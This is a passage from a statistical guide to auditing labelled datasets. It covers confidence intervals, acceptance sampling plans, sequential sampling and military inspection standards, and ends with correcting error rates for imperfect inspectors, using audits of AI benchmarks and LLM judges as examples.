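1. Raise D until the probability of finding two or fewer defects falls below 2.5%. This happens at 68, so the upper limit is 67 defective items.
2. Lower D until the probability of finding two or more falls below 2.5%. This happens at 2, so the lower limit is 3.

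The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is therefore 0.3% to 6.7%. If the buyer repeats the procedure on many batches, at least 95% of the intervals will contain the true rate.

Many textbooks teach a shorter formula based on the normal distribution. With p as the observed rate, the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Another option is the Wilson interval, which shifts the centre towards 50% to correct the normal formula's behaviour at very low and very high rates. The results for two defects in 100 items are:

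| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal interval | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson interval | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Exact interval, very large batch | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Exact interval, batch of 1,000 | 0.3% to 6.7% |

A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper limit in the first row is too low. When the sample contains no defects, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the batch is certain to be perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the textbook interval in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated data with true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

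The problem is worse at the low defect rates buyers hope for. If 5% of a very large batch is defective, a textbook interval from 100 items contains the true rate only about 88% of the time. Nearly all the misses make the data look better than it is. They happen when the inspector finds two defects or fewer, which puts the interval's upper limit below 5%.

Experts disagree about what to use instead. Klie and colleagues recommend the exact interval in their 2024 paper on quality estimation, while accepting that it requires slightly more inspection than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one because the exact interval is wider than it needs to be. Anglin considers both the Wilson and the exact interval reasonable. The choice makes little difference to a buyer because the intervals in the table differ mainly at the lower end, and a buyer worries about the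 upper end.

Klie and colleagues also calculated the margin of error for a batch of 1,000 at 95% confidence:

| True error rate | 100 items inspected | 200 items inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±4 points | ±2.75 points |
| 10% | ±5.5 points | ±3.75 points |

A sample of 100 items is too small to reliably distinguish a batch with 2% errors from one with 6%. Doubling the sample reduces the margin of error by only about a third.

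### When the sample has no defects

A clean sample doesn't prove that the batch is clean, but it does limit the error rate. If a share p of a large batch is defective, each inspected item has a probability of 1 − p of being good, and the probability that all n are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 15% after 20 clean items, below 3% after 100, and below 1% after 300.

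Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes a random sample, independent items and an inspector who would have noticed any defect.

### Why "inspect 10%" is not a standard of precision

Contracts and project plans often set the sample as a percentage of the batch. The same 10% gives very different results depending on the size of the batch:

| Batch | 10% sample | Upper limit on the error rate if the sample is clean | Chance of a clean sample if 5% of the batch is defective | Sample needed for about ±2 points at a 5% error rate |
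|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 24% | 58% | 82 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 313 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.28% | Practically zero | 436 |

In a batch of 100, a 10% check will usually find no errors even if 5% of the items are wrong. In a batch of 10,000, the buyer may be paying for twice as many inspections as necessary. At either size, a 10% sample with no defects puts the upper limit on defective items in the batch at between 24 and 28, which is about a quarter of the smaller batch but less than 0.3% of the larger one.

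The last column is calculated in two steps. For a margin m and an expected error rate p, a very large batch needs n₀ = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m² items. With p = 0.05 and m = 0.02, this is 456. A smaller batch of N items needs n₀/(1 + n₀/N), because each inspection leaves noticeably fewer items unchecked. For the carmaker's batches of 2,000, this gives about 370 images.

Exact calculations require samples 10–12% larger. For a margin of error of ±2 percentage points at an expected error rate of 5%, Klie and colleagues calculate a sample of 443 sentences for a collection of 3,380, and 501 for one of 24,799. The second collection is more than seven times as large, but its sample is only 13% larger.

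The buyer has to guess the error rate to choose a sample size. If the guess is too low, the margin of error will be wider than planned, so it is safer to assume a high error rate. A narrower margin also requires a much larger sample. In Anglin's calculations, an expected error rate of 10% requires 145 items for a margin of ±5 percentage points and 562 for ±2.5.

Few dataset makers do this arithmetic. In the survey of dataset papers by Klie and colleagues, those who checked a subset usually chose a round number of items, such as 100 or 200, or a fixed share, such as 5%. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) is an exception. It audited automatic labels on 19,405 publications using a sample of 1,000 that matched the collection's mix of sources, and it justified the sample size with a formula that includes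 the correction for a limited batch. The margin of error for this sample is about ±3 percentage points at an error rate of 50%, where the margin is widest.

A buyer who only needs to accept or reject a batch, without estimating its error rate, can often manage with fewer items.

### Weighting in practice: CyberGym and MisleadQA

CyberGym tests AI agents on 1,507 tasks, and in each one the agent must trigger a known security flaw in a program. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked whether each task's description, software patch and program versions matched the flaw in its crash report. A language model labelled every task twice. The two labels agreed for 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107.

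After the model had finished, Ding and Wu drew 90 tasks to check the 1,400 agreed labels. They grouped the tasks by label, sorted each group by task number and used a recorded seed for the draw. Two reviewers examined each task without seeing its label, and the authors settled any conflicts.

| Label | Tasks | Inspected | Share inspected | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency | 1,134 | 40 | 3.5% | 0 |
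| A flaw that fits the description remains in the fixed version | 149 | 25 | 16.8% | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 18.4% | 0 |
| Misleading description | 10 | 4 | 40.0% | 0 |
| Wrong patch | 9 | 3 | 33.3% | 0 |

The unweighted error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%, but both errors were in a group that the reviewers had inspected heavily. Weighting by group size gives (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

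Ding and Wu do not treat 0.85% as an upper bound, because the groups with no observed errors may still contain some. Their caution is justified, since the largest group holds 81% of the tasks and the reviewers inspected only 40 tasks in it. By the rule of three, that group's error rate could be as high as 3/40 = 7.5%, which would mean about 85 wrong labels in that group alone. The audit also doesn't cover the other 107 tasks, which experts decided, because they were not on the list from which the sample was drawn.

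In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to audit the 959 multiple-choice questions they had built to test whether misleading background texts lead AI models to wrong answers. Once the questions were final, they drew 150 using a recorded seed, without looking at how any model had answered. Six people who had not written the questions checked the sample, with two people checking each question. They confirmed one faulty question, whose texts might have been about a different person from the one named in the question.

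The observed rate is 1/150, or 0.67%. If the 150 were a simple random sample from a very large batch, the one-sided upper limit would be the value of p that solves

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ + 150p(1 − p)¹⁴⁹ = 0.05

The left side is the probability of finding no fault or one. The solution is about 3.1%, nearly five times the observed rate.

However, Wang and colleagues stratified the sample. The faulty question was one of 50 they inspected from a group of 192 about people and places with the same name. Weighting by group size lowers the estimated error rate to (192/959) × (1/50) = 0.40%. But questions about minimum wages make up 42% of the dataset and only 20% of the sample. The team found no errors in the 30 it inspected, which on its own is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 10% in that group.

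The 3.1% limit is therefore reasonable only if the minimum-wage questions are no worse than the rest. They are probably no worse, since they follow fixed templates and two AI models that screened the whole set flagged none of them. The limit also applies only to the faults that the checkers looked for. They checked whether the questions and texts followed the intended design, and assumed that the source facts were correct.

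### Samples of suspicious items

A buyer who wants to find as many errors as possible should audit the items most likely to contain them. Zhang (2026) did this in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* for a test of 1,082 questions about long documents. Zhang examined questions that an AI system had answered confidently but received no credit for, since the answer key is sometimes wrong when a capable system is marked wrong. This led to 106 corrections, including 26 to wrong answers and 19 to ambiguous questions. Ten of the 106 were needed because the file named for one document contained a different one.

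The corrections cover 9.8% of the questions, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate. Zhang lists roughly 95 more questions where a capable system disagreed with the key but nobody could prove the key wrong. Counting those as errors would raise the figure to 18.6%. Neither figure covers errors in questions nobody had reason to suspect, such as those where the system gave the same wrong answer as the key. Zhang acknowledges that the overall rate "remains unmeasured" without a random audit.

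Klie and colleagues' survey gives an example of how widely error estimates for the same dataset can vary. TACRED's creators inspected 300 examples from their collection of sentences with labelled relations between people, organisations and places, and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. A later team estimated around 50% from a smaller, biased sample. A third team checked the whole dataset and found a rate of 23.9%.

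Sample size doesn't explain the first TACRED estimate, although the survey uses that dataset to argue for larger samples. If the 300 examples were a random sample, the exact confidence interval would run from about 4% to 10%, far below 23.9%. The first inspectors probably missed errors or applied a looser standard, and checking more examples in the same way wouldn't have helped.

A buyer can combine a search for errors with a random sample. Suppose software marks 500 of 10,000 items as suspicious, and inspectors check all 500 and find 200 defective. They then draw 200 of the other 9,500 at random and find four defective, or 2%. The estimated defect rate for the whole batch is (200 + 0.02 × 9,500)/10,000 = 3.9%, whereas using only the suspicious items would have given 40%.

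A more flexible method gives every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for those likely to be informative. The inspector then weights each result to correct for the unequal chances, so an item with a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be checked. Poor predictions about where errors lie make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

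*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, using the submitted species and the camera's location to decide which records to check. The method typically needed 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, while an earlier method that drew records purely at random needed 4,021. Both methods let the buyer look at the results after every check and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, which would invalidate the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval.

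The savings depend on the data. On two of the four datasets Lin and colleagues tested, the textbook formula needed fewer checks than their method, although it relied on an approximation and knowing the true variation in advance. Targeted sampling also requires specialised software and a record of every selection probability. For a single batch of 2,000 images, a simple random sample of about 400 is easier to explain to the annotation company.

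## Setting the threshold for accepting a batch

A sample with 3% defects doesn't show by itself whether the buyer should take the batch. The buyer has to decide which error rate is good enough, which is unacceptable, and how often each kind of wrong verdict may occur. Four numbers express these decisions:

- The acceptable error rate, pₐ. A batch this good should pass.
- The unacceptable error rate, pᵣ. A batch this bad should fail.
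- The producer's risk, α, which is the chance that a batch with error rate pₐ fails.
- The consumer's risk, β, which is the chance that a batch with error rate pᵣ passes.

Suppose annotators deliver batches of 1,000 comments labelled as spam or not spam. The buyer is happy with 2% errors and can't use a batch with 5%. The buyer tolerates a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with 2% errors and a 20% chance of accepting one with 5% errors. Error rates between 2% and 5% form the indifference zone, where either decision is acceptable to the buyer. Narrowing this zone requires a larger sample, and distinguishing 2% from 2.1% would require checking almost every comment.

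Acceptance sampling turns the four numbers into a plan with a sample size n and an acceptance threshold c. An inspector checks n random items, and the batch passes if c or fewer are defective. If X is the number of defective items in the sample, the plan has to satisfy two inequalities:

P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is pₐ) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is pᵣ) ≤ β

The first protects the annotators and the second protects the buyer. The probabilities come from the same hypergeometric formula as the exact confidence interval.

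### Finding the smallest sample

No formula gives n and c directly, but a simple search does. Klie and colleagues describe it in their 2024 paper on quality estimation:

1. Start with a threshold of c = 0.
2. Find the largest sample that still satisfies the first inequality.
3. Find the smallest sample that satisfies the second.
4. If the smallest sample for the buyer is no larger than the largest one for the annotators, use it. Otherwise raise c by one and repeat.

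For the batch of 1,000 comments, the search runs as follows:

| Threshold c | Largest sample that is fair to the annotators | Smallest sample that protects the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 31 |
| 1 | 18 | 58 |
| 2 | 42 | 83 |
| 3 | 72 | 107 |
| 4 | 105 | 130 |
| 5 | 140 | 153 |
| 6 | 178 | 175 |

If the buyer allows no defects in the sample, checking even three comments gives a good batch more than a 5% chance of failing, but the buyer needs 31 checks to catch enough bad batches. Six is the smallest number of allowed defects (c = 6) that can satisfy both requirements, so the buyer inspects 175 comments and accepts the batch if at most six are wrong.

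A limit of six defects in a sample of 175 is 3.4%, well below the 5% error rate the buyer wants to keep out. If the limit were 5% of the sample, as many people would set it, eight defects would be allowed, and a batch with a true error rate of 5% would pass 48% of the time.

Klie and colleagues published a free Python package that does these searches, and *AccSamplingDesign* (Truong, Miranda and Kissling, 2026) presents one for the statistical language R that also draws the curves described next.

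### The operating characteristic curve

A plan also has consequences at error rates other than the two the buyer chose. The operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a batch passes at every true error rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the values for a sample of 52 from a very large batch with up to three defects allowed. They appear here beside those for the 175 comments:

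| True error rate | Chance of passing: 175 items, up to 6 defects | Chance of passing: 52 items, up to 3 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| 3% | 73.9% | 93.0% |
| 4% | 43.2% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| 6% | 7.4% | 62.0% |
| 8% | 0.7% | 39.4% |

Both curves start near 100% acceptance and fall towards zero as the batch's error rate rises. With a sample of 175 items, the curve drops steeply between error rates of 2% and 5%. With 52 items, it falls so slowly that a batch with 8% errors still has about a 40% chance of being accepted. A lower threshold would move the second curve to the left, but only a larger sample can make it much steeper. An ideal curve would drop vertically from 100% to zero at the chosen limit, which would require inspecting every item without error.

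An annotation company should look at the curve before it signs a contract. If its work usually has a 3% error rate, one batch in four will fail under the larger plan, even though the buyer considers 3% tolerable.

### How many accepted batches are bad?

A consumer's risk of 20% means that 20% of bad batches pass, not that 20% of accepted batches are bad. Klie and colleagues get this wrong when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below pₐ "with a chance of β". The probability that an accepted batch is bad also depends on how many bad batches the supplier delivers.

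Bayes' rule gives the answer. If b is the share of bad batches among all deliveries, then

P(bad, given that it passed) = b × β / (b × β + (1 − b) × P(a good batch passes))

Assume for simplicity that every batch has either 2% or 5% errors, and that two suppliers each deliver 1,000 batches under the 175-item plan:

| | Supplier with 20% bad batches | Supplier with 80% bad batches |
|---|---|---|
| Bad batches that pass | 40 of 200 | 158 of 800 |
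| Good batches that pass | 764 of 800 | 191 of 200 |
| Share of accepted batches that are bad | 5% | 45% |

The plan and its consumer's risk are the same in both columns, but a batch that passes is nine times as likely to be bad if it comes from the second supplier. Because 65% of the second supplier's batches fail, a buyer who keeps a record of verdicts will soon notice the problem. Without such a record, the buyer can't calculate what share of the passed batches are bad.

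### Stopping early

Everything so far describes single sampling, in which the inspector always checks the same number of items. This method is easy to schedule and to write into a contract, but it wastes effort on batches that are clearly good or clearly bad.

In double sampling, the inspector first checks a smaller sample and takes another only if the result is unclear. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) has a table that gives 90% confidence of rejecting a batch with 10% or more defective items. For batches of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector checks 34. The batch passes with no defects and fails with four or more. With one, two or three, the inspector checks another 34, and the batch passes if the two samples together contain at most three defects.

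A single sample of 66 with up to three defects allowed gives almost the same protection. Under either plan, a large batch with 2% errors passes about 95% of the time and one with 10% errors about 9%. But the double plan takes fewer checks on average:

| True error rate | Average number of checks, double plan | Checks, single plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 66 |
| 2% | 51 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 66 |
| 10% | 52 | 66 |
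| 20% | 36 | 66 |

The saving is smallest at 5%, where the first sample is often inconclusive. In the worst case, the inspector checks 68 items, two more than under the single plan.

Sequential sampling goes further and allows a decision after every item. The usual method, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947, keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at the unacceptable error rate and at the acceptable one. With limits of 2% and 5%, each defective item multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and each good item multiplies it by 0.95/0.98 = 0.969. For risks of 5% and 20% and a very large batch, the inspector

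- rejects the batch when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 16,
- accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.21, and
- otherwise checks another item.

A batch therefore passes after 51 good items in a row. Each defect raises the number of good items needed by about 30. Four defects among the first 32 items are enough to reject the batch.

If the true error rate lies in the indifference zone, the ratio can stay between the two limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues advise stopping at the sample size of the single sampling plan and applying that plan's threshold. They call this curtailment, which in double sampling means stopping the second sample as soon as the defects exceed the limit. Sequential sampling suits a single inspector working through a randomly ordered list on a screen much better than ten inspectors working in parallel, who have to pool their results after every item.

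### How much inspection the plans save

Klie and colleagues compared these plans with the sample sizes needed to estimate a confidence interval, using two settings. The strict setting had limits of 1% and 3% and an interval of ±1 percentage point. The relaxed setting had the limits of 2% and 5% used above and an interval of ±2 points. For a batch of 1,000, curtailed sequential sampling needed about half as many checks as estimating the interval.

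They then ran 1,000 simulated audits on each of two real datasets in which earlier researchers had counted the errors. CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news sentences with marked names, and 217 of the 3,380 sentences examined (6.42%) contain an error. IMDB is a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, with 499 errors among 24,799 texts (2.01%). The average number of checks was:

| Method | CoNLL-2003, strict | CoNLL-2003, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
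|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, planned for the acceptable rate | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Confidence interval, planned for the unacceptable rate | 1,389 | 443 | 1,993 | 501 |
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

Almost every audit of CoNLL-2003 rejected the data, which is the correct result because its error rate is above the upper limit in both settings. IMDB's error rate falls between the two strict limits, so audits under the strict setting gave mixed results. Under the relaxed setting, its error rate is only just above the acceptable rate, and most audits accepted the data.

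The savings depend heavily on the data. Sequential sampling needed only 92 checks to reject CoNLL-2003 under the strict limits, but 462 to decide about IMDB, where accepting or rejecting made little difference. In one case, single sampling needed 305 checks, more than the 260 needed for the smaller confidence interval. The comparison also depends on the chosen interval width, and only the interval estimates the error rate.

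The published sample sizes are inconsistent. Klie and colleagues write that relaxing the settings can halve the sample, but their chart's caption gives 428 items for the strict single plan and 425 for the relaxed one, both allowing up to eight defects. Recomputing the plans from the printed settings gives 360 items with up to seven defects allowed and 175 with up to six, which agrees with the text. The 428 fits a consumer's risk of 5% instead of the printed 10%. The 425 is probably a misprint for 245, which fits a risk of 10% instead of the printed 20%. The single-sampling figures in the simulations also fit these halved risks, so buyers who use the printed settings will need somewhat smaller samples than the table suggests.

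Klie and colleagues got these results from calculations and simulations, and they recommend trying the methods in live annotation projects. Such trials matter most for sequential sampling, because its advantage shrinks if real batches often fall in the indifference zone.

### Rules that annotation projects use

Projects that publish a rule for rejecting batches usually state what percentage of each batch they inspect and what percentage of errors they tolerate. For *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people compared videos from AI models that simulate a Minecraft world for two players. The team inspected a random 20% of each batch of judgments. If more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong, a different annotator redid the whole batch.

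Xu and colleagues don't state the batch size, and how well the rule protects against accepting a bad batch depends on it. For a batch of 1,000, the rule requires 200 checks and allows up to 20 errors. The batches in the main study must have been smaller, because it had three annotators with 300 comparisons each. If one annotator's 300 comparisons formed a batch, the rule required 60 checks and allowed up to six errors.

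| True error rate | Chance of passing, batch of 1,000 | Chance of passing, batch of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 10% | 56% | 61% |
| 15% | 1.5% | 16% |

With 1,000 judgments, the rule separates batches with 5% errors from those with 15% very well. But at 10%, the rate the team named as its limit, a batch is more likely to pass than to fail. A buyer who can't accept 10% should keep the 200 checks and lower the threshold to 13 errors. Only about 4% of batches with 10% errors would then pass, while a batch with 5% errors would still have an 89% chance of passing.

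Other projects audit samples without publishing a threshold. In *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 annotators labelled conversations with chatbots as safe or unsafe. Two or three times a week, the project's leads re-evaluated 15 random items out of every 100 that three annotators had completed. They sent corrections back with brief explanations, and annotators had at least one full working day between batches to review their work.

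Checking 15 items in every 100 gives annotators quick feedback, but 15 checks are too few to decide whether to accept those 100 items. If ten of the 100 are wrong, the sample will miss all ten 18% of the time. Over 2,000 items, the same routine produces 300 checks, which is enough for a good sampling plan. The team would only have needed to agree on a maximum number of errors in advance and then add up the errors from all 300 checks.

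*Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) had five annotators select and correct machine-written questions and answers about Chinese laws. Each annotator handled 96 documents, and the project director checked nine or ten of them. Annotators had to revise faulty work within 24 hours of feedback. The project also set no error limit at which all of an annotator's documents would be returned. This was less risky because two new annotators later reviewed every document without seeing the earlier decisions. When a full review follows, a small sample is mainly useful for catching misunderstandings early.

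### Industrial standards and switching rules

Factories in the 1920s and 1930s generally inspected either everything or a fixed share, such as 10%, according to Richter and Lorber's *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (1994), a study for the US Department of Defense. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed an alternative for the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, using tables where inspectors could look up a sample size and threshold that would limit the amount of defective product.

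The method spread during the Second World War. As NIST explains, the US military used it to test bullets, since testing every bullet would leave none to ship. The US Army published its own tables in 1942. These and later work by the Navy and Columbia University led to a common military standard, MIL-STD-105, in 1950. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, it became the international standard ISO 2859 in 1974, with minor changes. The Department of Defense cancelled the military version in 1995, but Quality Magazine notes that a civilian standard carried over its last revision.

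These standards start from an acceptable quality level, the worst average error rate that the buyer considers satisfactory over a long series of batches. Despite the name, a level of 2% doesn't entitle the supplier to deliver 2% defective items, and it isn't the chance that a particular batch will pass. For an isolated batch, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of the military standard, advises users to check the operating characteristic curve. It covers "data or records" as well as manufactured goods.

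In a long series, inspection becomes stricter or lighter depending on earlier verdicts:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive acceptances |
| Normal to reduced | Usually ten consecutive acceptances, few enough defects in their samples, steady production, and a decision that lighter inspection is desirable |
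| Reduced to normal | Any rejection, or irregular or delayed production |
| Tightened to no further inspection | Five rejections in total; the supplier must improve the process before inspection resumes |

Only the first inspection of each batch counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting corrected work. Cook (2022), in *Military Standard 105*, points out that such a scheme adapts to the results but doesn't depend on the inspector's mood, because both sides know the rules in advance. Cook also notes that the scheme wastes information by using verdicts instead of defect counts. This applies to the move to tightened inspection, but the move to reduced inspection does depend on the number of defects.

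An annotation buyer could use the same rules with the 175-comment plan. For tightened inspection, the buyer might keep the same sample size and lower the threshold from six defects to four. A batch with 5% errors would then pass 4% of the time instead of 20%, but one with 2% errors would pass only 74% of the time instead of 95%. Applying the tightened plan to every supplier from the start would be unfair. Under the normal plan, a supplier who always delivers 5% errors has a 64% chance of failing the first two batches and triggering the change, while one who always delivers 2% has only about a 2% chance of failing two or more of any given five batches.

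The rules assume a stable process, which annotation often lacks. If the guidelines change or new annotators join, earlier acceptances are weak evidence about the next batch, so it makes sense to return to normal inspection. Many projects are also too short to benefit much from reduced inspection. The carmaker's order of 50,000 images has 25 batches of 2,000, so reduced inspection could begin with the eleventh batch at the earliest.

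### Why not insist on zero defects?

A threshold above zero can look like permission to deliver bad work. Richter and Lorber describe this problem in US military purchasing, where a sampling plan might accept a batch with three defects in the sample and reject one with four. The public and Congress concluded that the Department of Defense was willing to pay for defective products. In 1987 the department ordered the removal of acceptable quality levels from its specifications and allowed only plans that reject a batch if the sample contains any defect. Without guidance on how to use such plans, contractors and government inspectors often checked every item instead, at great cost.

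In the search table for the 1,000 comments, a sample of 31 with no defects allowed protects the buyer against a batch with 5% errors as well as a sample of 175 with six allowed. But the smaller sample also rejects 47% of batches with only 2% errors. Zero-defect plans work best when the usual error rate is far below the unacceptable one. Few annotation projects are in that position, since the median error rate in Klie and colleagues' survey of dataset papers was 6%.

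### Limits that follow from the cost of errors

A buyer can derive the limits from what errors cost. Suppose checking an image costs $0.50 and an undetected defect costs $20 in wasted training and debugging. Checking a whole batch then saves money if more than 0.50/20 = 2.5% of the images are defective, assuming that inspectors find every defect and that repairs cost the same whenever they happen. The acceptable rate should lie below this break-even point and the unacceptable rate above it. If an undetected defect costs only $5, the break-even point rises to 10%, and limits of 2% and 5% would be needlessly strict.

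Rejections can cost far more than the sample. If the buyer checks every item in a rejected batch, the average number of checks per batch is

n + (1 − P(batch passes)) × (N − n)

For batches of 10,000 and a sample of 52 with three defects allowed, NIST gives an average of 70 checks per batch at an error rate of 1%, 753 at 3% and 2,655 at 5%. If a third of a supplier's batches fail, the buyer will usually save more by improving the guidelines or the training than by cutting a few dozen items from the sample.

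Limits can also differ by type of defect. The 1989 military standard sorts defects into critical, major and minor. Critical defects are those that could make a product dangerous or, in major equipment such as an aircraft, stop it from doing its job. The standard allows a separate quality level for each group and applies the switching rules to each group independently. In the carmaker's data, missed pedestrians might form the critical group.

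Suppose the carmaker can't accept a batch of 2,000 images in which 1% have an unlabeled pedestrian. If the inspector checks a sample of 277 images and rejects the batch on finding even one such image, that batch would pass only 5% of the time. The inspector can also check the same sample for lesser defects and accept up to eight images that have them. A batch with lesser defects in 5% of its images would then pass about 5% of the time, and one with them in 2% would pass 91% of the time.

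The strict limit causes some good batches to fail. A batch with only two missed pedestrians in 2,000 images has a 26% chance of failing. If it also has a 2% rate of lesser defects, its overall chance of passing is about 0.74 × 0.91 = 67%. Each extra limit adds another way for a good batch to fail, so separate limits are best reserved for defects with serious consequences.

Test data usually needs stricter limits than training data. A model can often learn a class despite some randomly mislabelled examples, but every wrong label in a test set distorts the model's score. Systematic errors do the most damage. If annotators leave out scooter riders in 5% of the test images, a model that finds everyone can be marked correct on at most 95% of them. A model that ignores scooter riders can score 100%, so the carmaker would choose the more dangerous model. Test sets are also usually much smaller than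 training sets, so checking most or all of one may cost less than choosing the wrong model.

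## Measuring the errors that inspectors make

The sampling plans so far assume that inspectors notice every defect and never reject good work. Let p be the batch's true error rate, s the share of defects an inspector catches, and f the share of good items the inspector wrongly flags. The observed error rate q will then be, on average,

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 8% of a batch is defective, and the inspector catches 60% of the defects and never flags correct work. The observed defect rate is 0.6 × 8% = 4.8%, which is within a 5% limit. Under the plan that checks 175 of 1,000 comments and allows six defects, this batch should pass less than 1% of the time. With this inspector, it passes about 25% of the time. Checking a larger sample would only make the estimate of 4.8% more precise.

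Wrong flags raise the observed rate. If the same inspector also flags 3.5% of the good items, the observed rate is 4.8% + 3.2% = 8.0%, which happens to be the true rate, although 40% of the flagged items are good. Errors also partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a language model checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. It made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was only four percentage points off. Such an inspector may be good enough for judging a whole batch, but not for choosing which items to send back.

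### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is 4.8%/0.6 = 8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula using the standard terms sensitivity for s and specificity for 1 − f.

The buyer rarely knows s and f exactly. If an inspector catches 18 of 30 known defects, the exact 95% confidence interval for s runs from 41% to 77%. An observed rate of 4.8% could then mean a true rate between 6.2% and 11.8%, even before allowing for the sampling error in the 4.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for when the buyer has to estimate s and f from a sample.

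When defects are rare, f matters more than s, because nearly all the items are good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so s was 87.1% and f was 3.2%. If an annotation audit had these error rates and an observed defect rate of 5%, the corrected defect rate would be 2.2%. But 3 wrong flags in 94 are compatible with an f from about 1% to 9%, so the true defect rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. A buyer who expects few defects needs to measure f on several hundred good items.

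The correction can also give a negative rate, which is impossible, when the observed rate is below f. In the review study, the researchers set negative rates to zero. In the catalogue study, the researchers had only three labels for estimating specificity on a film dataset, and three of the dataset's four corrected rates fell below zero. They kept the uncorrected rates as their main result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, since any error in q is divided by that difference.

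The buyer can adjust the limits once instead of correcting every audit. For an inspector who catches 60% of defects and flags nothing wrongly, limits of 2% and 5% become observed rates of 1.2% and 3%. The buyer then looks for a sampling plan that separates those two rates, which requires a larger sample.

### Planted defects and blind experts

One way to measure s is to plant known defects. The buyer takes items that experts have confirmed as good, adds defects to some of them, and mixes them into the audit without telling the inspectors. The planted defects don't count towards the batch's verdict, and someone has to remove them afterwards.

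Planting errors does not measure wrong flags, so the buyer needs a second measurement. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a model that looks for mistakes in scientific papers. The study planted 90 errors in 15 altered copies to measure how many the model caught. People also checked 316 flags the model had raised on 60 published papers to see how many were right. The share of flags that are right is not 1 − f, because calculating f also requires the number of good items the inspector passed.

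The detection rate depends heavily on which types of error the buyer plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer caught 53.3% of planted numerical errors but only 8.9% of planted citation errors. Its detection rate would be 31% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 13% on a test with nine citation errors for every numerical error. People's detection rates also vary by type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 crowd workers check emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell of the table, but 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the written rules.

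It is therefore safer to report a detection rate for each type of defect and weight the rates by how common each type is in real deliveries. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) uses 100 planted errors and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble natural ones.

Natural defects avoid that problem, but someone has to find them first. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently, in random order, without seeing the original label or a model's prediction. They then discussed their disagreements. The buyer can use labels agreed in this way to calculate both s and f for the regular inspectors. Even a careful expert's first label is a poor standard on its own. Of the labels the experts changed during the discussion, 69% changed in the same direction, which the researchers took as a sign that contradictions are hard to find and that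 not everyone notices them at first.

If no expert is available, two regular inspectors can judge the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate doesn't include defects that both missed, but the number of defects that both found can help estimate how many those are.

### Estimating what both inspectors missed

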